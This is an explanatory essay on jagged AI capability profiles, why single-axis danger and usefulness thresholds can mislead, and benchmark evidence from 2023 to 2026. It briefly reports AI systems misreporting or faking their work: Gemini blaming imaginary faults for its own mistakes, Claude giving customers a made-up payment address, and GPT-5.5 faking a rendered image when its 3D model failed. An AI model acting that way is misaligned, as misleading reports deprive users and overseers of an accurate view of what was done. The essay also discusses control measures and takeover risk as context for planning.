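# Uneven AI capabilities and the problem of single-axis thresholds

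## Capability thresholds drawn on a single line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system's effects on the world change enough that people should treat it differently. Developers, governments and forecasters use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, or when to slow down. The simplest way to picture a threshold is as a mark on a ruler, with AI moving up the ruler as it becomes more capable over time. Different marks show where it becomes able to do valuable work or cause terrible damage. This kind of mark is called a single-axis threshold, meaning a point on one scale of capability beyond which people consider AI useful, dangerous or in need of safeguards.

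A single capability scale describes AI models poorly. They far outperform human experts at some tasks and do badly at others that most people find easy, so two models at the same level may differ a good deal in what they can do. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The disagreement has practical consequences because some plans for managing the development of very powerful AI depend on stopping, or at least slowing, at the right level.

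A well-known chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* places AI models on a single scale. It shows the computing power behind the models rising, with human stages marked on the right-hand side. OpenAI's GPT-2 is level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high schooler, and the line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner cited this chart as the epitome of the view that today's unevenness will go away. A child who reaches high school has gained reading, arithmetic and common sense more or less together, so a reader who accepts the high schooler label for GPT-4 also accepts that it has that whole set of abilities.

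### Why people look for two thresholds

An AI system below the danger threshold is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this argument total inability, and lists it as one of four kinds that a developer could give for thinking its systems unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The others appeal to control measures strong enough to contain the system, to its trustworthiness despite being able to do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Only the argument from inability works without knowing what the system is inclined to do or how well the control measures work. A developer who can show that a model is below the danger threshold can therefore postpone the harder arguments, but may postpone them for too long if the threshold is in the wrong place.

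The usefulness threshold matters because the outlook for safety changes once AI can do serious safety work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up work on making AI more capable. In the other, people safely use AI to speed up work on keeping AI safe. If the first loop uses abundant AI labour while the second still depends on human researchers, safety falls behind quickly unless developers hold back a great deal and for a long time. Carlsmith defines safety work broadly, to include alignment research (making AI systems behave as people intend), closing security holes through which a rogue AI could escape, watching for rogue activity, forecasting, and helping rival developers or states negotiate and verify agreements.

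*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, would pause AI at one capability level meant to be both safe enough to control and capable enough to do alignment research. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. In their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", which is like human experts but cheaper and faster. Kokotajlo says that stopping there helps prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. He also relies on these systems to do the alignment research. He argues that a decade of purely human work probably would not be enough, but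 that a billion human-level AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might plausibly succeed in a few years, provided that they are themselves aligned and not deceiving anyone.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith gives the clearest account of the gap between the two thresholds, building on a model he had published earlier. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) places the power of the most advanced AI systems along "a single rough dimension", which covers both what the systems can do and what people give them the means to do. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which ends at the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" affect this: safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation identifies where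 the range ends, and capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back.

The sweet spot is a zone on the same line, and it has two conditions:

- Frontier AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically, if people succeed in eliciting that ability, which means getting the systems to show it.
- Disempowering humanity is not an option for these AIs, given the countermeasures that people have taken.

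In a note to the second condition, "not an option" means that the AIs have no way of disempowering humanity that would succeed with more than trivial probability. They might lack the skill, face good defences, or not pursue goals of their own at all. The first condition depends partly on how well people can draw out the model's abilities, and the second also depends on how well they have defended everything around it, so a model inside the zone could fall outside it if defences were weaker.

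The general term for such a zone is a "window", meaning the period of development in which AI is useful enough to matter for a given purpose but cannot yet cause a given catastrophe. Carlsmith's sweet spot is the window where the purpose is improving safety and the catastrophe is the disempowerment of humanity. Other purposes and catastrophes would have their own windows.

Let *u* be the capability level at which AI becomes useful enough, and *d* the level at which it becomes able to cause the catastrophe. The window runs from *u* up to *d*, so its width is *d* − *u*. If frontier capability rises at a steady rate *r*, the window lasts for (*d* − *u*)/*r*. Better elicitation lowers *u*, better countermeasures raise *d*, and restraint lowers *r*. If *d* is no higher than *u*, there is no window, a possibility that Carlsmith takes seriously.

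How long the window lasts depends as much on the rate of progress as on the window's width. A window that would take two years to cross at the present pace would take six months if AI-driven research made progress four times as fast, and AI inside the window is probably good enough to drive such research. But AI can also help build the countermeasures that raise *d*, so people who reach the window may be able to widen it.

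Whether the window is a sensible place to slow down also depends on its width. Carlsmith reasons that if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, it is better to use it inside the window than earlier, because the time gained can go to AI-driven safety work, and better than later, when the systems could already take over. If developers cross the window in a few weeks, a slowdown would be very hard to time so that it falls inside.

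He does not think the reasoning is decisive. The supply of restraint may not be fixed, since early efforts could make later ones easier by giving people practice at coordination and building the institutions for it. Racing ahead and promising to stop at the last moment also invites the suspicion that nobody will stop.

### What the line leaves out

In a note to the earlier essay, Carlsmith calls capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and says his model extends naturally to many dimensions, where the aim becomes to avoid unsafe regions of capability space. He also says that different security factors might have different sweet spots, since AI might be able to help with coordination at a lower capability level than alignment research requires. His diagram of a world without a sweet spot puts the two thresholds in the same place, but he grants that the ability to disempower humanity might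 come first.

A commenter on the second essay, whom Carlsmith addresses as John, also raised the point, calling one-dimensional capability "obviously an oversimplification, but a reasonable conceit for a toy model", so long as everyone remembers that it is a toy. He was more critical of the safety range, which depends on much besides capability, such as how well a company coordinates its staff, and he asked what pattern in the world would justify dividing the problem this way. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and decided against them, giving up subtlety for simplicity. Another commenter proposed a graph with axes for alignment, capability and time. This would distinguish a well-behaved system from a rogue one of equal ability, but still treat capability as a single axis.

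Replacing the line with a space of many abilities changes more than Carlsmith's short note suggests. On a line, a model that improves steadily from useless to dangerous must pass through every level in between, so if *u* lies below *d*, it cannot avoid the window. In a space of many abilities, "useful" and "dangerous" are each a region, and the window is the part of the useful region that lies outside the dangerous one. Development can miss even a large window, because models can gain the dangerous abilities before the useful ones. But a developer who could train some abilities and hold back others might keep a model in the window while it continued to improve, which is impossible if all improvement is movement along one line.

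### The argument against one number

The objection to single-axis thresholds takes the unevenness of AI and draws a conclusion from it in four steps:

1. AI models have uneven capability profiles: a model's levels on many separate abilities, taken together, show great strengths beside great weaknesses.
2. Usefulness and danger draw on different abilities.
3. Those abilities need not rise together.
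4. So one number for a model's capability fixes neither the point at which AI becomes useful nor the point at which it becomes dangerous.

The first three steps are premises about how AI systems are built and what they can do, and later sections test each one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that useful safety research requires a score of 80 for research judgement, and that a devastating cyberattack requires a score of 80 for finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that scores 90 for judgement and 30 for exploitation is useful and harmless. A model with those scores reversed is dangerous and no help with safety. A third model, which scores 60 on both, is neither useful nor dangerous. All three average 60, so nobody could tell them apart from the average alone.

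Unevenness alone would not produce this result. If research judgement always trailed skill at exploitation by exactly 20 points, every profile would be uneven, but a single score could still mark both thresholds exactly, at two different values. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and someone defending a single line can accept the other two and concede little.

The strength of the second premise depends on which catastrophe people have in mind. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new bioweapon with the help of a model that is powerful in biology and unimpressive elsewhere. But the article also grants that some risks, including loss of control, do depend on artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost everything humans can. The upper edge of Carlsmith's sweet spot concerns loss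 of control, so the most persuasive examples of narrow danger apply to windows other than his. Someone could believe that biological danger needs its own threshold and still think that a broad measure of ability gives a fair warning of AI takeover.

On the third premise, Toner recommends paying less attention to where the curves end up and more to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She argues that if progress were even, people who hope to use AI for safety research might reasonably wait for better models before trying hard. If it is uneven, safety work could be one of the abilities that lag, so they need to push now for AI to do it well. Carlsmith also worries that the abilities needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed to automate the research that makes AI more capable. In that case, AI would speed up progress towards dangerous systems before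 it could do much to make that progress safer.

If abilities rise together only loosely, a single number could still narrow each threshold to a range. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on how long the window for stopping lasts. A measure that locates the danger threshold to within a year of progress is good enough if the window lasts five years, but of little use if it lasts six months.

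## What an uneven capability profile is and how to measure it

An AI model is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from that of humans. Most adults find it easier to recognise a face than to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. A model with the same imbalance would not be jagged in this respect.

### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec described a mismatch of this kind. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. People now repeat this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, as a general rule that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for AI, and vice versa.

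The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the rule. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for AI. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both and predicting stock prices is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely find such tasks interesting. They pay more attention to tasks like playing soccer, which machines do worse than people, or searching the web, which machines do better. A sample of only tasks like soccer and web search will seem to confirm the rule, whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

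The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. Using it improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on another. The paper calls the boundary of AI's abilities a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that look equally difficult to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work. Language models could easily generate ideas, for example, but some had difficulty with basic maths. The journal version (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes jaggedness as "systematic differences" between how well AI suits various tasks and what people would expect from human abilities.

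Their frontier separates tasks where AI helps people from tasks where it makes their work worse. Where it lies depends partly on the people, since a consultant who spots a wrong answer is harmed less by it than one who trusts it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in July 2024, when he wrote of "jagged intelligence" in models that could solve complex maths problems but could not correctly answer whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy began to doubt that he had come up with the word independently.

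### Unreliability, differences between models and narrow AI

Some authors use "jagged" for a different problem. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns models that answer one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly, perhaps because of a small change in phrasing or formatting. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the word for both this and unevenness across tasks. In one of its examples, researchers at Apple took a school maths problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Such additions made several models do much worse.

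Such failures are unreliability on one task, whereas jaggedness here means variation from one ability to another. If a model and the average person both answered 70 per cent of questions correctly in every subject, the model would not be jagged, but it would still be wrong three times in ten. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by treating variation between repeated attempts as uncertainty about a score.

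The line between unreliability and a weak ability depends partly on how finely someone divides the tasks. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examined a neural network that had learned to make predictions about positions on a board. Its errors clustered near the cut-off values where the correct category changes, although the researchers could read the underlying sum from the network's internal state on 97 to 98 per cent of boards. These errors would look like ordinary unreliability if the board task were listed as a single task, but like a weak ability if positions near a cut-off were listed separately.

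Jaggedness also differs from variation between models. If one model is better at writing and another at coding, either one's profile could still be close to the human pattern or far from it. All the leading models could also share a weakness, and then switching between them would not avoid it.

Narrow AI is different from AI with an uneven capability profile. A chess program plays far better than any human but can do nothing else, and nobody expects it to draft a contract. A general-purpose language model will attempt almost any written task, so people who see it do one task brilliantly may assume it can do others.

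### How to calculate a jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, set out a way to measure how jagged a model is. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, reduce a profile to one number in five steps:

1. Choose a list of *N* abilities, with a test for each.
2. Find the mean human score on each test, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean.
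3. Subtract the human mean from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human mean.
4. Clip the z-scores at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, any z-score above 3 counts as 3, and any below −3 counts as −3.
5. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. This is the jaggedness index, *J*.

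If *z*ᵢ is the clipped z-score on test *i*, and *m* is the mean of all the clipped z-scores, then

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *m*)² ].

The index runs from 0 to *C*. A model scores 0 if it is the same number of standard deviations from the human mean on every test, even if it is much worse than people at everything. Clipping stops one very large score from dominating the result and prevents infinite values, which could otherwise arise on tasks that no human can do.

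Their worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest, on which the human mean is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual reasoning puzzles, on which the mean is 64.2 per cent and the standard deviation is 22.8 percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the first and 41 per cent on the second, so its z-scores are:

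- Mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99
- Visual reasoning: (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49. With only two tests, *J* is half the distance between them, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, has a higher mean and a lower *J*.

| Model | AIME 2025 score | Maths z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | Visual z-score | Mean | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
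| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

On these tests, Gemini became more capable and less jagged. Most of the change came from the visual puzzles, where it gained about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in mathematics. Two tests are enough to illustrate the method but not to establish a trend in how jagged AI models are.

### Weaknesses of the index

The result depends on which abilities are on the list. Morris and colleagues discuss three sorts of list. The first uses cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists group into about ten to twenty broad categories. The second uses practical skills such as coding, which are easier to relate to real work but number around 14,000 in one European catalogue. The third uses the tasks for which people actually use AI, which change with the economy. Even a small change to a list can matter. Adding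 three more maths contests to the worked example would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* from 1.50 to 1.20 if it did equally well on them, even though the model itself had not changed. Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox applies here too, since a list of tasks chosen because AI does surprisingly well or badly at them will make any model look jagged.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from people whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the visual baseline is for people in general. Ordinary adults would do much worse on AIME, so comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with them would raise its mathematics z-score. If that score reached the limit of 3, *J* would be 2.01 instead of 1.50.

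Tools also complicate the comparison. Morris and colleagues compare the model alone with people working unaided, but a model that is bad at arithmetic may do well with a calculator. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to give the people in the baseline the same tools. This is closer to how people use AI, but if the system can search the internet for a historical date, the test no longer measures how much it remembers.

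Clipping can make *J* fall even when a model is more uneven than its predecessor. If a model has z-scores of 3 and 0 and its successor has 6 and 1, the gap grows from 3 to 5, but the 6 is counted as 3, so *J* falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99th percentile. They also mention a median-based method that is less sensitive to extreme scores.

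The tests' maximum scores also limit the unevenness that *J* can measure. Full marks correspond to a z-score of only 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would have a *J* of 0.47, and so would any later model with perfect scores, however uneven its abilities were beyond the range of the tests.

Even with perfect tests, the index would not show where a model's strengths lie. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores were swapped, so that it was excellent at visual puzzles and poor at mathematics, *J* would still be 1.50. The index also cannot distinguish a narrow system from a general one. A program with a clipped z-score of 3 on one of ten tests and −3 on the other nine would have a *J* of 1.8, the same as a model that scores 1.8 on five tests and −1.8 on the other five. Their means, −2.4 and 0, would distinguish these two systems, but a mean and a *J* together still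 do not show which abilities are strong, so anyone who needs to know what a model can do has to look at the profile.

### Floors and spikes

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's floor and its spikes. The floor is the level the model reaches on every ability considered, and a spike is an ability far above its general level. They treat progress towards artificial general intelligence as a rise in the floor, and expect a higher floor to make new spikes more likely. In the two-test example, the floor rises from −1.02 to 0.47 and the higher score rises from 1.99 to 2.29, but the fall in *J* does not show that both improved.

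A floor is hard to interpret without knowing which tests are on the list. Adding a test can lower the floor but never raise it, so almost any model will have a low floor on a long enough list. A longer list also gives more chances to find a spike.

Coey (2026) points out in *On Jaggedness* that people who judge AI by its worst abilities see slow progress, while those who judge it by its best see fast progress. Which view is more useful depends on the task. A model that finds one correct proof has solved the problem, whatever else it gets wrong, but a single failure may be unacceptable if it causes irreversible harm. Coey also warns that judging a model with very uneven abilities by its weakest one looks cautious but isn't, because by the time that ability reaches human level, the model's average and best abilities will be well beyond it.

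Burnell and colleagues keep the whole profile instead of reducing it to an index. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention and memory, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. For each faculty, they propose reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms, using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes the floor easy to interpret, because a system above the median on all ten does better than at least half of the sample in every faculty. But percentages don't show the full height of a spike, because a system that narrowly beats everyone gets the same 100 per cent as one that is vastly better. Filling in such a profile would require new tests, since Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition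 (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### The objection that people are uneven too

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". No person is equally good at everything, so calling AI jagged may only mean that its unevenness differs from ours. Morris and colleagues therefore compare models with groups of people instead of individuals. A model counts as smooth if its results rise and fall on the same tasks as the group's.

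This makes the index harsher than it looks, because most individuals would not score zero either. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 across the population, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, with many exceptions. If the scores follow a bell curve, individual people's *J* on those two tests would average about 0.4. To judge fairly how strange a model is, we would need to compare its *J* with individual people's *J* on the same tests, but Morris and colleagues don't give those figures.

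The stronger reason to keep the human comparison is that people rely on it when they interpret test results. In humans, one skill often predicts similar skills, but The Yale Review's essay argues that this does not hold for AI. People who design tests for humans also assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam covers only some of what a lawyer needs, so it is informative only if people who pass tend to have the other skills too. The same score from an AI model is weaker evidence that it could do the job. Coey similarly argues that institutions have experience with the ways people differ but may not be able to handle an AI model that is uneven in an unfamiliar way.

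Comparisons with humans are less helpful for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A z-score shows how far a model is from the human average, not whether it can carry out a particular research task or attack. A score two standard deviations above the average may be far higher than one task requires but far too low for another.

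## Where AI models were strong and weak from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have gathered evidence that AI models' capabilities are uneven. Much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced, and newer models have overcome several of the best-known weaknesses. Other weaknesses remain, but some of these come from the tools a model uses or from the test, rather than the model itself.

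### Consultants with GPT-4

The term "jaggedness" comes from an experiment run in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as suggesting ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks than those without it and worked 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their answers more than 40 per cent higher in quality. The other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet would mislead anyone who did not also read the interviews closely. About 84 per cent of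 the consultants without AI gave the right advice, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with GPT-4.

The drop is large, but it comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because they expected GPT-4 to handle it badly. The experiment therefore showed that a serious weakness could exist alongside a strength within the ordinary work of one profession, but not how common such weaknesses were. It also measured people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone.

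### PhD-level questions, crossing lines and a small shop

Toner compared how the leading models of 2024 did on their own on two very different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 correctly answered about half of GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions written so that a web search will not reveal the answers. The same models struggled to tell whether the lines in a simple picture crossed once or twice. Toner guessed that her three-year-old, whom she had not tested, would be able to do this within a year.

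This is much better evidence of jaggedness than the consultants' results, because the same models showed both the strength and the weakness while working without a consultant. The pattern also reverses the human one, since almost anyone who can answer doctoral questions in physics can count how many times two lines cross.

Her examples from 2025 involve longer and messier work. In AI Village, a project that gives AI models their own computers and a shared goal, several models competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini set up a web store and made some sales, then wrote a blog post about technical faults that it said had held it back, including a publish button that did not respond. According to an editor's note on the post, all but one of these faults were imaginary, and Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place.

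Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Claude decided what to stock, set prices and chatted with customers, and the shop sold things. But when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude only promised to consider it. It gave some customers a payment address it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not checked what they cost. It also told one customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

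One run of one shop is only anecdotal evidence, and Anthropic had no human shopkeeper for comparison. It still usefully supplements the tests, because exam questions do not require keeping track of costs and promises over weeks. The mistakes show what a 2025 model could get wrong, and current models may not make the same ones.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures a model's profile across ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score.

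| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
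| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, improving in seven of the ten abilities but not in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. As a result, its scores were slightly more uneven, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the ten abilities, compared with 2.7 for GPT-4. The true increase in unevenness may be larger, because GPT-5 received the maximum score in mathematics and in reading and writing.

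*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks the same results down further and shows that some middling scores are averages of very good and very bad ones. On retrieval, both models got 67 per cent for fluency, which includes coming up with ideas and words quickly, and zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for working memory combined a perfect score for text with 25 per cent for images and zero for sound.

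The zero for memory storage covers linking unrelated pieces of information, remembering stories and events, and recalling things word for word. GPT-5 could use information in the current conversation but did not retain it afterwards. Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing about two months later, treats this as a major source of jaggedness, because a worker who cannot learn from past mistakes will struggle with many jobs, however clever they are. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so the zero is a finding about the models of 2025.

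The choice of abilities also limits what the result shows. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch, and did not try to measure professional skills or economic value. A model could score well on all ten abilities and still do a particular job poorly, or it could do the job well despite a low score by using tools that make up for the weakness.

### How far time horizons differ between kinds of work

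METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. On METR's original tasks, β was about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, the horizon for 80 per cent success is about a fifth of the horizon for 50 per cent.

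The original tasks were almost all software and research work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine other benchmarks, using existing public scores. It found that horizons for software, maths contests and science questions ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs as a person would. If a model's software horizon was 100 minutes, its computer-use horizon would be between 1 and 2.5 minutes.

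Computer use was improving about as fast as software. The 50-fold gap between them is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. But the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months, so it was falling further behind the others each year.

Time horizons do not suit every kind of work. Models could correctly answer questions about hour-long videos more than half the time, but METR found that they did almost as well on long videos as on short ones, so there was no length at which they began to fail. The computer-use estimates are also rough, because METR tested few domains where horizons were short and had to infer some horizons from a single overall score by assuming that success fell with task length at the usual rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed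 METR's software data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even with an error that large, models would still have much shorter horizons in computer use than in software.

Time horizons on software tasks have grown a great deal since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR then built a suite with longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in the new suite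 that take a person about a working week.

If the time horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months from about two minutes in March 2025, it would have reached roughly an hour by late 2026. That is a projection, but new tests have also moved toward longer tasks. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to one of the benchmarks METR used, take a person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original. They require a model to work across several programs and websites and keep track of what it has done.

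Models are uneven within software too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the remaining third. A 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks therefore depended mostly on which tasks the model was given, rather than on luck in each attempt.

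### Mathematics and medicine at the end of 2026

Basic maths was still a standard example of AI weakness when Karpathy wrote about jagged intelligence in 2024. By the end of 2026, maths was one of AI's strongest areas.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5 per cent when the tier came out in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it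 since 1859.

Diagnosis is another strength. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The gap was smaller on the typical cases because the physicians did better on them, while the system did about equally well on both, which is unusual by human standards.

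Some visual weaknesses have also shrunk quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, which passed the human mean on the visual puzzles in the worked example by Morris and colleagues, came out in November 2025. That month, Google also released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw coherent text. One Useful Thing describes how this removed an obstacle to making presentations. Earlier models could plan and write the content well enough but had to produce slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google's NotebookLM could now make each slide as a picture.

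### Freelance work, robots and voting rules

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid freelance work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports 240 projects in 23 fields, worth over $140,000 in total. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

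When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had a rate of 2.5 per cent. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. With only 240 projects, chance could move the highest figure by nearly five points either way, but the rise since 2025 is too large for chance to explain.

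Even so, Fable 5 fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. The comparison is demanding, since a second freelancer would not always match the first either. But judging by the examples, many of the failures were almost certainly real. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the prongs were crude. None of its three deliverables on display would have passed as finished work. GPT-5.5 was asked to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to fake the picture.

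The index also gives the clearest evidence that human effort is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not do jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. This is a direct problem for using the time horizon as a general measure of ability. It works well on software, where METR developed it, but a model with a week-long horizon in software may fail at a transcription job that takes a person an hour.

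Physical work is harder to compare with work on a screen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, such as places where objects are not where the robot expects them. Self-driving cars are the main exception. They are deployed on a mass scale and have promising early safety records. METR, however, found that self-driving improved more slowly than any other domain it examined, using data only from Tesla. The two findings could both be true even of a single system, because an ability can improve slowly and still be good enough to use. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that the time a task takes a human may not be the best measure of its difficulty for a robot.

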